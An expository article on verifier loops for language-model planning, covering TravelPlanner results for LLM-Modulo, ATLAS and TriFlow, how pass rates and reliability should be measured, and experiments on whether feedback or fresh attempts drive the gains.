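| Calendar Scheduling | 36.9% → 61.6% | 56.1% → 83.3% | 72.9% → 88.8% |

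All three models are now long out of date, so their scores are only of historical interest. Still, the loop helped in every case, and prompting methods did not produce the same gains. On *TravelPlanner*, GPT-4o-mini scored 2.8% with a plain prompt, 2.2% with chain-of-thought and 0% with ReAct. The loop also gave the models up to ten attempts instead of one, so we can't tell from the table how much of the gain came from the checks themselves.

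Even with the loop, GPT-4o produced an acceptable plan within ten rounds for only 43 of the 180 *TravelPlanner* requests, although every request had a solution. On Trip Planning, the loop improved GPT-4o's results by a large margin overall but by less on the hardest cases. With ten cities to visit, GPT-4o went from 0 to 6 correct routes out of 200, and GPT-4o-mini found none with or without the loop.

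The checks were the benchmarks' own scoring code, with one correction. The original code for Calendar Scheduling accepted only a single stored answer and would have rejected other valid meeting times, so Gundawar and colleagues changed it to accept them all. The verifier therefore applied the same rules as the grader, which makes this a clean test of the loop but also a best case, since a company has to write its own checks and can get them wrong.

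A verifier's guarantee can be narrow. In Meeting Planning, the verifier checked only the format and whether each meeting was possible at the stated time and place. As described, it would accept a schedule that included only one friend, even though the task was to meet as many friends as possible.

### Can a model write the checks?

Gundawar and colleagues also asked GPT-4-Turbo to write the *TravelPlanner* checks as code. Each prompt described the purpose of the check, the layout of the plan, and the databases and functions available. The budget check, for example, had to add up the cost of transport, meals and accommodation for the right number of travellers. After small repairs, mostly to syntax and calls to existing functions, the checks worked as well as the benchmark's own.

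Writing checks is a sensible use of a model that can't be trusted to apply a rule every time. The model writes the rule as code once, a person can review and test that code, and the program applies it the same way to every plan. The test conditions were favourable, though, because the researchers already had correct checks to compare with the new ones. A developer starting from a written policy would have to find the mistakes without that comparison.

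### What happens when the attempts run out

The guarantee also depends on the last line of the loop, which returns no plan when every attempt has failed. In an earlier case study, *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (May 2024), Gundawar, Verma and colleagues raised GPT-4-Turbo's final pass rate on *TravelPlanner* from 4.4% to 20.6%. But the system delivered a plan for every request, so about four in five plans were invalid. The scores evidently included last attempts that the checks had rejected. That does no harm in a benchmark, but a service that passed those plans on to customers would lose the guarantee.

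The same study also ran the loop on GPT-3.5-Turbo with different sets of checks. The final pass rate was 5.0% with all the checks, 2.8% with only the commonsense checks, 1.6% with only the checks on hard constraints such as the budget, and 1.1% with only the format check. Each rate represents between two and nine plans, so the differences are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the guarantee.

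### ATLAS and TriFlow

Two later systems changed the loop in different ways. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, had the system search for travel data and work out the constraints for itself. Chen, Suleiman and Chen (2026), in *TriFlow*, used rules to build the outline of the trip and checked it as it grew. Their results on the 180 *TravelPlanner* validation requests were much higher than LLM-Modulo's:

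| System | Base model | Travel data | Checking | Final pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Modulo (November 2024) | GPT-4o | Supplied in the prompt | Code, on the whole plan | 23.9% |
| ATLAS (September 2025) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Found by the system | A prompted language model, on the whole plan | 44.4% |
| TriFlow (December 2025) | GPT-4o | Retrieved by the system | Validators, at each stage | 91.1% |

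ATLAS handles missing information, which retries alone can't fix. If the search returns only rooms that ban pets, the model can't produce a valid plan for a traveler with a pet, however many times it rewrites the trip. The ATLAS checker can return "valid", "invalid" or "unsatisfiable", and "unsatisfiable" triggers a new search. On one request, the first search found a drive from Pittsburgh to Baltimore but no way back. The system then looked up flights in both directions and used them in the plan.

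The new searches raised the final pass rate more than extra checks did. With a single search, allowing three checks gave a pass rate of 31.1%, and allowing five gave 32.2%. Keeping three checks but allowing up to five more searches raised the rate to 44.4%. On the 1,000 test requests, the full system reached 35.0%, compared with 19.5% for ReAct with the same model.

But the ATLAS checker is a prompted language model, so it doesn't provide LLM-Modulo's guarantee. Its prompt even tells it to ignore a room's maximum occupancy. ATLAS delivered a plan for every validation request, but 55.6% of them broke at least one benchmark rule. Some failures came from unusual rules that the user never stated, such as the ban on repeating a restaurant. When Choi and colleagues gave the system two such rules, the final pass rate rose to 59.4%.

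ATLAS also reached 83.9% in a test with live web search, but only after the experimenters had twice told it which constraints its plans violated. It scored 26.1% on its first plans and 69.4% after one correction. The experimenters' feedback served as an external verifier. The test also left out room types and house rules, because ordinary web searches rarely return them.

*TriFlow* leaves less to the model. It first retrieves and validates the relevant flights, rooms and restaurants. Rules then help set the order of the cities and the number of days in each. Next, the system fills in transport, rooms and meals, and a validator checks each suggestion. Later steps may not break a constraint that earlier steps satisfied. Finally, the system runs up to eight rounds of improvements and keeps a change only if the plan remains feasible.

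*TriFlow* and the LLM-Modulo test used the same base model and the same requests, so most of the gap between 23.9% and 91.1% probably comes from the software around the model. Chen and colleagues don't test the stages separately, so it's hard to say which matters most. They also report 97.7% with GPT-4o-mini on TripTailor, a benchmark built from real-world travel data. Checking early lets the model correct a bad choice before it builds the rest of the trip around it. *interwhen* (2026) goes further by checking a model's reasoning while it's still being written. It extracts checkable steps, such as moves in a maze, runs code on them and feeds any errors back into the reasoning.

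Early decisions can also cause violations if the system cannot revise them. *TriFlow* passed 96.7% of the easy *TravelPlanner* requests but only 80.0% of the hard ones, and Chen and colleagues attribute some of the remaining violations to such decisions. Jeong and colleagues' filter had the same weakness.

*TriFlow* also delivered a plan for every request, so 8.9% of its plans were invalid, although the paper refers to "guaranteed feasibility". A sound final check against all the benchmark's rules could have withheld those plans. The final pass rate would still have been 91.1%, but no traveller would have received an invalid plan.

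## How should a gain in constraint satisfaction be measured?

The final pass rate doesn't show whether a system withholds its invalid plans or delivers them, so measuring how well a system enforces hard constraints takes several numbers. Comparing two systems also requires knowing what each was told and how many attempts it had.

### Counting constraints and counting plans

Most travel-planning studies use the measures that Xie and colleagues defined for *TravelPlanner*. *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (November 2026) still reported all of them. The *delivery rate* is the share of requests for which the system produces any plan. In the original tests, an agent failed to deliver if it got stuck in a loop or used up its 30 steps.

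The *micro* pass rate counts constraints, while the *macro* pass rate counts plans. If $P$ is the set of plans tested and $C_p$ is the set of constraints that apply to plan $p$, then

$$\text{micro} = \frac{\text{constraints met, summed over all plans}}{\sum_{p \in P} |C_p|}, \qquad \text{macro} = \frac{\text{plans that meet every constraint in } C_p}{|P|}$$

Studies report a micro rate, the share of all constraints satisfied, and a macro rate, the share of plans that satisfy every constraint. They report both separately for commonsense constraints and for the user's explicit ones. The final pass rate is the share of plans that satisfy every constraint in both groups.

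*TravelPlanner* has 13 kinds of constraint, eight commonsense and five explicit. Suppose a plan had to meet all 13, and a system met each one 95% of the time, independently of the others. The share of fully valid plans would be

$$0.95^{13} \approx 0.51$$

The micro rate would be 95%, yet about half the plans would be unusable. To get 95% of plans fully right, the system would have to meet each constraint about 99.6% of the time. Without independence, the share of valid plans could be anywhere from 35% to 95%. It would be 95% if all the failures fell in the same plans, and 35% if no plan had more than one failure, because 13 × 5% = 65% of plans would then contain one. (Real requests include only some of the five explicit constraints, so their plans have slightly fewer ways to fail.)

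The same gap appears in real results. In early 2024, when the prompt supplied all the travel data, GPT-4-Turbo met 80.4% of commonsense constraints and 47.1% of explicit ones, but only 4.4% of its plans met every constraint. Results also varied widely between individual constraints, which the average doesn't show. On the test requests, the model never repeated an attraction, but only 29–37% of its plans met the minimum-stay rule, depending on the difficulty of the request.

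Micro rates can rank systems in the wrong order. Choi and colleagues ran two multi-agent planners, EvoAgent and PMC, with Gemini 2.5 Pro. EvoAgent met 57.9% of explicit constraints and PMC met 43.3%, while their commonsense rates were almost equal. Yet PMC's final pass rate was nearly twice as high, at 23.3% against 12.2%. The final pass rate is the better main measure for hard constraints, and micro rates are mainly useful for finding which rule needs work.

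### Valid plans, invalid plans and no plan

A request can end with a valid plan, an invalid plan or no plan. The final pass rate is the share of requests that end with a valid plan, so it does not distinguish between an invalid plan and no plan. The *violation rate* used here is the share of requests for which the system delivers a plan that breaks at least one constraint.

Goh, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Programming over Thinking*, tested several methods with GPT-5 on *TravelPlanner*'s 1,000 test requests. One was HyperTree Planning, which breaks the task into subtasks and solves them in text. Another had the model write the constraints for a general-purpose solver, using a Python library called CPMPy. The table splits their results into the three outcomes, along with two ReAct agents from the original 2024 tests on the 180 validation requests:

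| Method | Model | Valid plan | Invalid plan | No plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperTree Planning | GPT-5 | 11.5% | 88.5% | 0% |
| CPMPy | GPT-5 | 12.2% | 4.4% | 83.4% |
| ReAct | GPT-4-Turbo | 0.6% | 88.8% | 10.6% |
| ReAct | Gemini Pro | 0% | 28.9% | 71.1% |

The two GPT-5 methods have almost the same final pass rate, but HyperTree Planning produced 885 invalid plans and CPMPy produced 44.

A traveller who gets no plan knows to look elsewhere, but one who gets an invalid plan may pay for a non-refundable room before learning that it doesn't allow dogs. If an invalid plan costs the traveller $200 on average and a missing plan costs $10 in lost time, HyperTree Planning's failures cost about $177 per request and CPMPy's about $17. The ranking would reverse if having no plan were much worse than having a flawed one, as it might be in an evacuation. The violation rate means little without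 the final pass rate, because a system that never returns a plan has a violation rate of zero.

*TravelPlanner* can't show whether a system declines at the right times, because every request in it has a valid plan. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on data-analysis projects, includes tasks on which the agent should stop and scores them separately. GLM-5.3-Flash was less reliable on those tasks than on tasks where it should proceed, while Claude Sonnet 5 was more reliable on them.

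Papers also use different denominators for the final pass rate. Xie and colleagues divide the number of valid plans by all the plans tested, whereas Choi and colleagues divide it by the number of delivered plans. If a system answers 40 of 100 requests and 30 of its plans are valid, its final pass rate is 30% of requests but 75% of delivered plans. Delivery rates also need to be compared with care. In *VeriTrip*, a travel benchmark from 2026, Xu, Tian and colleagues count any output that a program can parse as delivered. *ChinaTravel* (2024) notes that the delivery rate of a plain language model mostly reflects formatting, while that of a search-based system also reflects whether the search found a plan.

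### Succeeding every time

A single run per task doesn't show whether an agent would follow the rules again tomorrow. *τ-bench* (2024), a set of simulated customer-service tasks with written policies, introduced a measure called pass^k for this. It is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ trials of the same task, averaged over tasks. The older measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ trials succeeds. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ trials, the estimates for that task are

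$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Suppose the agent plans the trip correctly in 7 of 10 trials. There are 120 ways to choose three of the 10 trials. All three succeed in 35 of these choices, so pass^3 is 29%. At least one succeeds in 119 of them, so pass@3 is 99%.

Agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly on these measures. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks and fails the rest has a pass^5 of 60%, while one with a 60% chance on every task has a pass^5 of about 8%. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran current models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once but only 17.6% every time. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth in average success (58.3%) but second in the share of tasks solved in all 20 trials (46.9%).

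For a model without a verifier, pass^k is closer to what a user experiences. With a sound verifier, pass@k is more relevant, because the verifier can pick out a valid plan from several attempts. This works only if failed attempts do no harm. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that both formulas assume earlier trials don't change the outside world for later ones.

But a system can be consistently wrong. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a system that turns company policies into rules for reviewing contracts. It got 93.4% of decisions right in a single run, and got 92.1% right every time across ten runs. Its mistakes were therefore mostly the same each time, so running it again would not reveal them.

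### What a fair comparison holds equal

An experiment meant to show the effect of a verifier should compare two systems that otherwise match, with the same model version, written constraints, tools, and travel data. How the model gets the data can matter a lot. GPT-4-Turbo's final pass rate on *TravelPlanner* was 0.6% when it had to search for flights and rooms, and 4.4% when the prompt supplied that information.

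The systems also need comparable budgets, because extra attempts or longer reasoning can raise a score without any verifier. In *Reasoning in Token Economies*, Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) measured budgets in model calls, money and tokens, the chunks of text that models read and write. They allowed each method up to 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question. Their baseline was *self-consistency*, in which the model answers the same question many times and the most common answer is chosen. They compared it with Reflexion, which made up to ten attempts with nine reflections between them, and with a debate among six copies of the model. On most datasets, self-consistency did better than both, and Reflexion did worst.

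Those experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on questions with short answers, so they don't settle the matter for planning. A majority vote is hard to apply to plans because two valid trips may have no flight or hotel in common. Some gains also remained when the methods had equal budgets. On the number puzzle Game of 24, a method that explores several lines of reasoning beat self-consistency with GPT-4, though not with GPT-3.5.

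Newer work has mostly tested teams of agents. *PACE* (2026) reviews several audits of such teams, and in most of them the team's advantage shrank or vanished once a single agent had the same budget. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) provides a counterexample. It uses language models to check artificial websites built for training agents, and a coordinated set of checks raised the share of feasible tasks from 70.4% to 87.4% with nearly the same number of tokens as a single model doing the checking.

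Researchers have to decide which tokens to match across systems. In a pilot for *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), a single agent read 57 tokens for every one it wrote. Matching the total would mostly have penalised teams of agents for rereading the same prompts, so the study matched the tokens each whole system wrote, including hidden reasoning and messages between agents. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found the reported token counts unreliable and instead matched the token budget it requested from the model. A requested budget is easy to reproduce, but the model may not use all of it.

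Limiting tool calls isn't enough to make a comparison fair either. Choi and colleagues allowed every method up to 120 tool calls, but on three-day trips *ATLAS* generated a median of about 9,500 tokens, compared with 1,100 for ReAct. Part of its advantage over ReAct could come from those extra tokens. The comparison with EvoAgent and PMC is fairer, because they generated about 7,100 and 6,700 tokens on the same trips. *ATLAS* still had a much higher final pass rate than either over the whole validation set (44.4%).

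The stopping rule should also match, or the report should at least state it. A loop with a verifier stops when a plan passes. If a baseline without a verifier writes ten plans, the experimenters have to specify which one it returns. Counting the baseline as successful when any of the ten is valid would in effect give it a perfect verifier. The cost of a valid plan also has to include the money spent on failed requests. For example, a loop that costs $0.10 per request and finds valid plans for 25 of 100 requests costs $0.40 per valid plan.

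### When the verifier is also the scorer

Gundawar and colleagues tested LLM-Modulo using the same code to check plans and to grade them. Every accepted plan was therefore certain to be graded valid, so the experiment measured only how often the model found one within ten rounds.

A test in which the verifier and the scorer share code can't reveal mistakes in that code, because the same mistakes would affect both. Writing the verifier from the stated rules and scoring the plans it accepts with separate code would be a stronger test.

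In *VeriTrip*, Xu and colleagues score plans against a checked database that the agents can't see. The agents search 8,210 web documents, some of them outdated or contradictory. If a verifier relied on a wrong price from one of these documents, it could accept a bad plan, and scoring against the database could catch it.

Separate scoring code can still be too lenient. The budget check that Xu and colleagues give as an example accepts totals up to 1.5 times the stated limit, so a $1,300 trip would satisfy the traveller's $900 budget.

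### When one system knows more of the rules

With a direct prompt, GPT-4o scored 8.3% on *TravelPlanner* in Gundawar and colleagues' study and 23.6% in Goh and colleagues' study. Both prompts supplied the travel data, and neither system had a verifier.

The lower score comes from the 180 validation tasks and the higher one from the 1,000 test tasks. This difference probably doesn't explain the gap, because GPT-4-Turbo's direct score was 4.4% on both sets in 2024, and *ATLAS* did worse on the test set than on the validation set.

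The prompts differed more. Gundawar and colleagues gave one example plan and asked for details that "align with commonsense". Goh and colleagues gave every baseline eight additional rules, including that the traveller changes cities only on odd-numbered days, that no restaurant may appear twice, and that a trip can't combine driving with flights. A traveller would be unlikely to guess some of these rules, but they either match what the scoring code enforces or make a passing plan easier to find.

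Disclosing the two unusual rules, which raised *ATLAS*'s final pass rate by 15 points with Gemini 2.5 Pro, also raised it from 23.3% to 33.3% with Claude Sonnet 4. Disclosure could therefore explain much of GPT-4o's 15-point gap, but the example plans also differed, and the model version may have differed too. Nobody has run the two prompts side by side on the same requests.

When a back-prompt reports that a room breaks the minimum-stay rule, the model also learns that the rule exists. LLM-Modulo raised GPT-4o's score from 8.3% to 23.9%, but Goh and colleagues got about the same score from a single prompt that included the extra rules. Putting the rules in the prompt might therefore have produced some of the loop's gain. If the loop returned no plan after ten failures, it would still have the advantage of withholding invalid plans, which made up 76.4% of the plans from the single prompt.

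### How much a small test can show

*TravelPlanner*'s validation set has 180 tasks, and many studies use fewer. The usual 95% confidence interval, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$ for a pass rate $\hat p$ on $n$ tasks, is unreliable at these sizes. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using it with fewer than a few hundred tasks. If a system passes 20 out of 20 tasks, the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, which ignores the uncertainty from testing so few tasks.

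For sets of 15 to 100 tasks, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval for a pass rate:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

The 95% confidence interval runs from 84% to 100% for 20 out of 20, from about 5% to 13% for GPT-4o's 15 valid plans out of 180, and from about 21% to 26% for the 236 out of 1,000 in the later study. Chance in the choice of tasks is therefore unlikely to explain that gap.

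When two systems attempt the same tasks, a paired comparison is more informative than two separate intervals. Suppose a prompted model passes 20 of 40 tasks and a version with a verifier passes 27. The tasks that both pass or both fail say nothing about which is better. McNemar's test uses only the tasks on which they differ:

| Only the verifier version passes | Only the prompted version passes | Mid-p value |
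|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 15 | 8 | 0.15 |

Both rows have totals of 27 and 20, but the first is much stronger evidence of a real difference. The p-value is roughly the chance of a split at least this uneven if the two systems were equally good. "Mid-p" is a variant that suits small samples. Readers can't run this test if a paper publishes only the totals.

Small differences between methods are often inconclusive. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) compared a team of agents with a single agent on 40 tax cases, using token budgets that were meant to match. The team was 6.5 percentage points more accurate, but the study reported the result as inconclusive under a rule set in advance.

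Results can also vary between runs. Gundawar and colleagues report 23.9% for GPT-4o with the basic loop in their main results, but 21.1% for what appears to be the same setup in a later experiment, a difference of five tasks. Running each task several times helps, but 20 runs of one task don't count as 20 tasks. *One Success Isn't Reliability* therefore calculates its intervals by resampling whole tasks, each with all 20 of its results.

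Confirming a very low violation rate takes many test tasks. If a system breaks no rules in $n$ independent tasks, the 95% upper limit on its true violation rate is about $3/n$. For 180 tasks the limit is 1.7%, which is about 170 rule-breaking plans a day for a service that issues 10,000. Testing alone would take about 3,000 tasks with no violations to show that the rate is below one in a thousand. A sound verifier makes that test unnecessary for the constraints it checks, but someone still has to establish that the verifier is sound.

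## Does the gain come from the verifier, its feedback or the extra attempts?

Compared with a single prompt, a generate-and-test loop gives the model more attempts, uses a program to decide which one to keep, and may explain in the back-prompts what was wrong. In 2024, Stechly and colleagues ran a controlled experiment to separate these effects. They kept the model and the problems fixed, and changed only the checker and the information that went back to the model. The model was GPT-4-0613, a version from June 2023, so the scores are out of date.

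### Four puzzles and one model

The experiment used 100 problems from each of four domains. In Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, it must use a limited number of colours to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match. Blocksworld is the standard block-stacking puzzle, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with obscured names. VAL checked the plans for both block puzzles, and simple programs checked the other answers.

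After each rejection, the model received all its previous answers with the feedback on them, for up to 15 rounds. In the self-critique condition, GPT-4 also checked the answers, in a separate prompt. With a sound verifier, the feedback was a bare rejection, the first error or a list of every error. In another condition, the model got the original prompt each time, with no history or feedback, until the verifier accepted an answer. The last baseline was self-consistency, a majority vote over 15 answers with no verifier.

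| Method | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 5% | 16% | 40% | 4% |
| Self-critique | 3% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Verifier, bare rejection | 36% | 38% | 60% | 10% |
| Verifier, first error | 38% | 37% | 87% | 8% |
| Verifier, every error | not tested | 34% | 83% | 6% |
| Verifier, up to 15 fresh attempts | 28% | 40% | 68% | 9% |
| Verifier, up to 25 fresh attempts | 42% | 44% | 72% | 14% |
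| Majority vote of 15, no verifier | 6% | 14% | 42% | 4% |

Without a verifier, extra attempts made almost no difference. Majority voting scored within two points of a single attempt in every domain, though voting suits plans poorly. A verifier can't raise the score by itself either. With one attempt per problem, it could only withhold the 60 invalid Blocksworld plans, leaving the score at 40%. With a verifier and up to 15 fresh attempts, the score was 68%. This 28-point gain required both, so it makes little sense to divide it between them.

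### Why self-critique lost valid answers

Self-critique also had up to 15 rounds, yet it scored lower than a single attempt in three of the four domains. The drop in graph colouring, from 16% to 2%, is too large to be chance, but the drops in Game of 24 and Mystery Blocksworld were only two and four problems respectively and could be.

Stechly and colleagues measured GPT-4's errors as a checker separately. They gave it a mixture of its own answers and answers they had constructed to be right or wrong:

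| Domain | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4% (320 of 3,071) | 20.7% (213 of 1,029) |
| Graph colouring | 6.5% (25 of 382) | 95.8% (113 of 118) |
| Blocksworld | 18.6% (64 of 345) | 15.5% (24 of 155) |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5% (2 of 397) | 97.1% (100 of 103) |

In graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected nearly everything, including valid answers. *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) reports an earlier version of the colouring experiment. GPT-4 produced a valid colouring at some point for 40 of the 100 graphs, but as the checker it judged none of them valid. In 39 cases it reported a conflict that didn't exist, and the loop continued. The remaining valid colouring counted only because it was the last answer before the rounds ran out.

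If a program had decided when to stop and GPT-4 had still written all the criticism, the score would have been 40%. The loop scored about the same with accurate feedback from a sound verifier. In this domain, then, letting GPT-4 decide when to stop lowered the score, and the quality of the criticism hardly mattered.

False acceptance was the bigger problem in Game of 24, where most of GPT-4's answers were wrong. The checker approved 10.4% of wrong answers, and at that rate the chance of approving at least one of 15 is about 81%. Prompting the checker to reason step by step cut its false acceptance rate to 0.2% but took 17 times as many output tokens. The loop's score rose from 3% to 32%, close to the 38% with a sound verifier. The same change didn't help in graph colouring, where the score was 0%, or Blocksworld, where it was 53%. Later experiments with newer models have found self-critique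 more useful.

Self-critique helped only in Blocksworld, but the error counts for that domain are inconsistent. The paper reports 359 correct verdicts out of 500, while the errors in the table imply 412. A breakdown by type of plan gives 49 false acceptances instead of 64. It also shows that GPT-4 accepted 17 of the 45 invalid plans it had written itself (38%). The overall false acceptance rate is lower partly because it includes random plans, all of which GPT-4 correctly rejected.

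Even 38% is far below the 84% false acceptance rate from the 2023 Blocksworld study by Valmeekam and colleagues. The study counted only the plans left when the loop stopped. Whenever GPT-4 rejected an invalid plan before the last round, a new plan replaced it, so the remaining invalid plans were mostly ones it had approved. The 84% therefore overstates how often GPT-4 would approve an invalid plan in a single check.

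That study found 40% for a single attempt, 55% with self-critique and 88% with VAL. The same research group ran both studies on GPT-4, and the first two scores are identical to those in the 2024 paper, which probably reuses some of the same runs. The two papers shouldn't count as independent evidence.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt at a problem produces a valid plan with probability $p$, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, and $k$ attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

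$$1-(1-p)^k$$

For graph colouring, one attempt solved 16% of the problems. With 15 attempts the formula predicts $1 - 0.84^{15} \approx 93\%$, but the experiment found 40%. It was too optimistic in every domain:

| Domain | One attempt | 15 attempts: formula | 15 attempts: found | 25 attempts: formula | 25 attempts: found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 54% | 28% | 72% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 93% | 40% | 99% | 44% |
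| Blocksworld | 40% | over 99% | 68% | over 99% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 46% | 9% | 64% | 14% |

Some of the gap may come from *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the model's output is. The 2023 colouring study used temperature 0, where the output is nearly always the same, for the single answers and temperature 1 for the repeated attempts, so $p$ for the repeated attempts may not be 16%. But no single value of $p$ fits the results at both 15 and 25 attempts. A value of about 3.3% gives the observed 40% after 15 attempts but predicts 57% after 25, when the observed rate was 44%.

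The formula goes wrong because it treats every problem as equally difficult. If problem $i$ has its own success probability $p_i$, the expected share of $N$ problems solved within $k$ attempts is

$$1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_i)^k \;\le\; 1-(1-\bar p)^k$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of the $p_i$. Suppose the model has a 40% chance on each of 40 graphs and no chance on the other 60. The average is 16%, as in the experiment. After 15 attempts the model has almost certainly solved all 40 of the easier graphs and none of the others, which gives 40%. The real graphs can't have split quite so cleanly, since ten more attempts raised the score by four points.

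Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, tested the effect of unequal difficulty using Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems. On each problem, the chance of still having no correct answer fell exponentially, consistent with the formula. The average over all problems improved much more slowly because a small fraction had extremely low success rates. In such cases, the share of problems still unsolved after $k$ attempts can shrink roughly in proportion to $k^{-\alpha}$, where a smaller $\alpha$ means more very hard problems. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) calculates that halving the unsolved share takes $2^{1/\alpha}$ times as many attempts, which is four times as many when $\alpha = 0.5$.

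More attempts can still be worth the money. On Game of 24, Stechly and colleagues solved 70% of puzzles with 150 fresh attempts per puzzle and a sound verifier. Tree of Thoughts, a more elaborate method in which a search program prompts the model to propose and rate partial solutions, had scored 74% at roughly the same cost. If all the puzzles were equally difficult, the 28% solved with 15 attempts would have implied 96% with 150.

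A verifier can only select from the plans the model produces. On Mystery Blocksworld, 25 attempts left 86 of the 100 problems unsolved, and a better verifier would not have helped because VAL was already sound. In practice, more fresh attempts will not solve a problem if the model's chance of success on each one is zero or as low as one in a million.

### Does the content of the feedback matter?

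Fresh attempts leave each $p_i$ unchanged, but feedback could raise it by steering the model towards plans that it would rarely write from the original prompt. However, Stechly and colleagues conclude that the amount of feedback made very little difference, and three of their domains support this. In graph colouring, for example, the score was 38% when the model was told only that its answer was wrong and 34% when it was given every error.

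Their Blocksworld results suggest the opposite. A bare rejection gave 60% (95% Wilson interval 50–69%) and naming the first error gave 87% (79–92%), so chance is an unlikely explanation. Naming the error also beat 25 fresh attempts, which reached 72%. In the 2023 Blocksworld study, Valmeekam and colleagues found 37 of 50 problems solved with a bare rejection and 43 of 50 with the first error named. They concluded that detail had little effect. The six-problem difference could be due to chance, but it is in the same direction. Listing every error was no better than naming the first one in either study.

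The claim that detail hardly matters is therefore too broad, even for GPT-4. It is harder to explain why detail helped in only one domain. In their 2023 study of graph colouring, Stechly and colleagues found that GPT-4 did respond to feedback, recolouring 94% of the conflicting pairs that the verifier named first, but its final score did not improve. Changing one point's colour can easily create a new clash with another neighbour. GPT-4 also followed false feedback just as often, recolouring 94% of the pairs that it was wrongly told were in conflict.

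In Blocksworld, VAL reports the first impossible action and the precondition it violates. If the model tries to pick up a block that has another on top, the message almost states the missing step. But Mystery Blocksworld has the same structure, and reporting the first error didn't help there (8%, against 10% for only rejecting the plan). The model apparently has to understand the message well enough to act on it.

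GPT-4's own criticism rarely contained this kind of information. As a checker, it rejected 70 of 100 Blocksworld plans that contained an impossible action, but it identified the action and its unmet precondition in only eight. This may partly explain why self-critique reached only 55% while accurate feedback reached 87%.

Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, looked at which details help. Two small, older models had to write short plans for 50 text-adventure games, with at most four calls per game:

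| Feedback after a rejected plan | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error message, with the position of the bad command | 28% | 16% |
| Labelled record of the position and the bad command | 36% | 18% |
| Position, bad command and up to 12 commands allowed at that point | 70% | 58% |

Nearly all the gain came from the list of allowed commands. For the trip with the dog, the verifier would similarly list the rooms that accept pets and fit the remaining budget, instead of just reporting that the chosen room bans pets. This feedback gives the model part of the solution, and a verifier can provide it only when it can work out the alternatives. The experiment did not test fresh attempts, so it shows that the content of feedback matters when a model repairs a plan, but not that repair is better than starting again.

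### Repairing a plan or starting again

Each round of feedback adds to the text the model must process in later rounds, so counting rounds understates the computation that feedback requires. Suppose each answer and its feedback together are as long as the original prompt. If the model receives the full history every time, it processes one prompt's worth of text in round 1, two in round 2 and fifteen in round 15, or 120 in total. Fifteen fresh attempts need only 15. A developer could therefore run many more fresh attempts with the same amount of computation. In Game of 24, graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, 25 fresh attempts did better than every kind of feedback over 15 rounds.

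Showing a model its earlier failed attempt can also make it do worse. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (Li and Li, 2026) tested this on mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Qwen3.6-27B got four attempts at each of 167 difficult problems. It solved 45 when simply told to produce a correct proof, but only 18 when the prompt showed one of its own failed proofs, which it often copied. Adding the correct error message raised the number to 40, while adding an error message from a different problem raised it to only 26 or 27. The content of the message clearly mattered, but mostly because it offset the harm from showing the failed proof. Much of that recovery came from problems where the failed proof used an obsolete version of Lean's syntax.

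DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model specialised in proofs, solved 34 of 137 problems from the plain instruction but only 12 when given the failed proof and its error message. In longer runs on 11 problems per model, with up to 64 attempts, repair showed no advantage over fresh attempts for either model, even when both methods were given the same number of tokens.

Feedback did beat independent restarts in *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026). Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote short lists of rules for steering a simulated robot past a moving obstacle, and a program checked whether the robot would reach its goals and avoid collisions with high enough probability. The feedback showed where runs were most likely to go wrong, which rule was responsible and how risky each possible move was. On 42 grids that the model had not seen,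 the rules passed the check 91.3% of the time with feedback and 77.0% with independent restarts. Both methods used about 56 model calls per set of training grids. The model's first answer passed 76.2% of the time, so restarting added only 0.8 percentage points.

| Task and model | Fresh attempts | Detailed feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, GPT-4, up to 15 attempts | 68% | 87% |
| Graph colouring, GPT-4, up to 15 attempts | 40% | 37% |
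| Lean proofs, Qwen3.6-27B, 4 attempts | 27% | 24% |
| Lean proofs, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, 4 attempts | 25% | 9% |
| Robot rules, Claude Haiku 5.5, about 56 calls | 77% | 91% |

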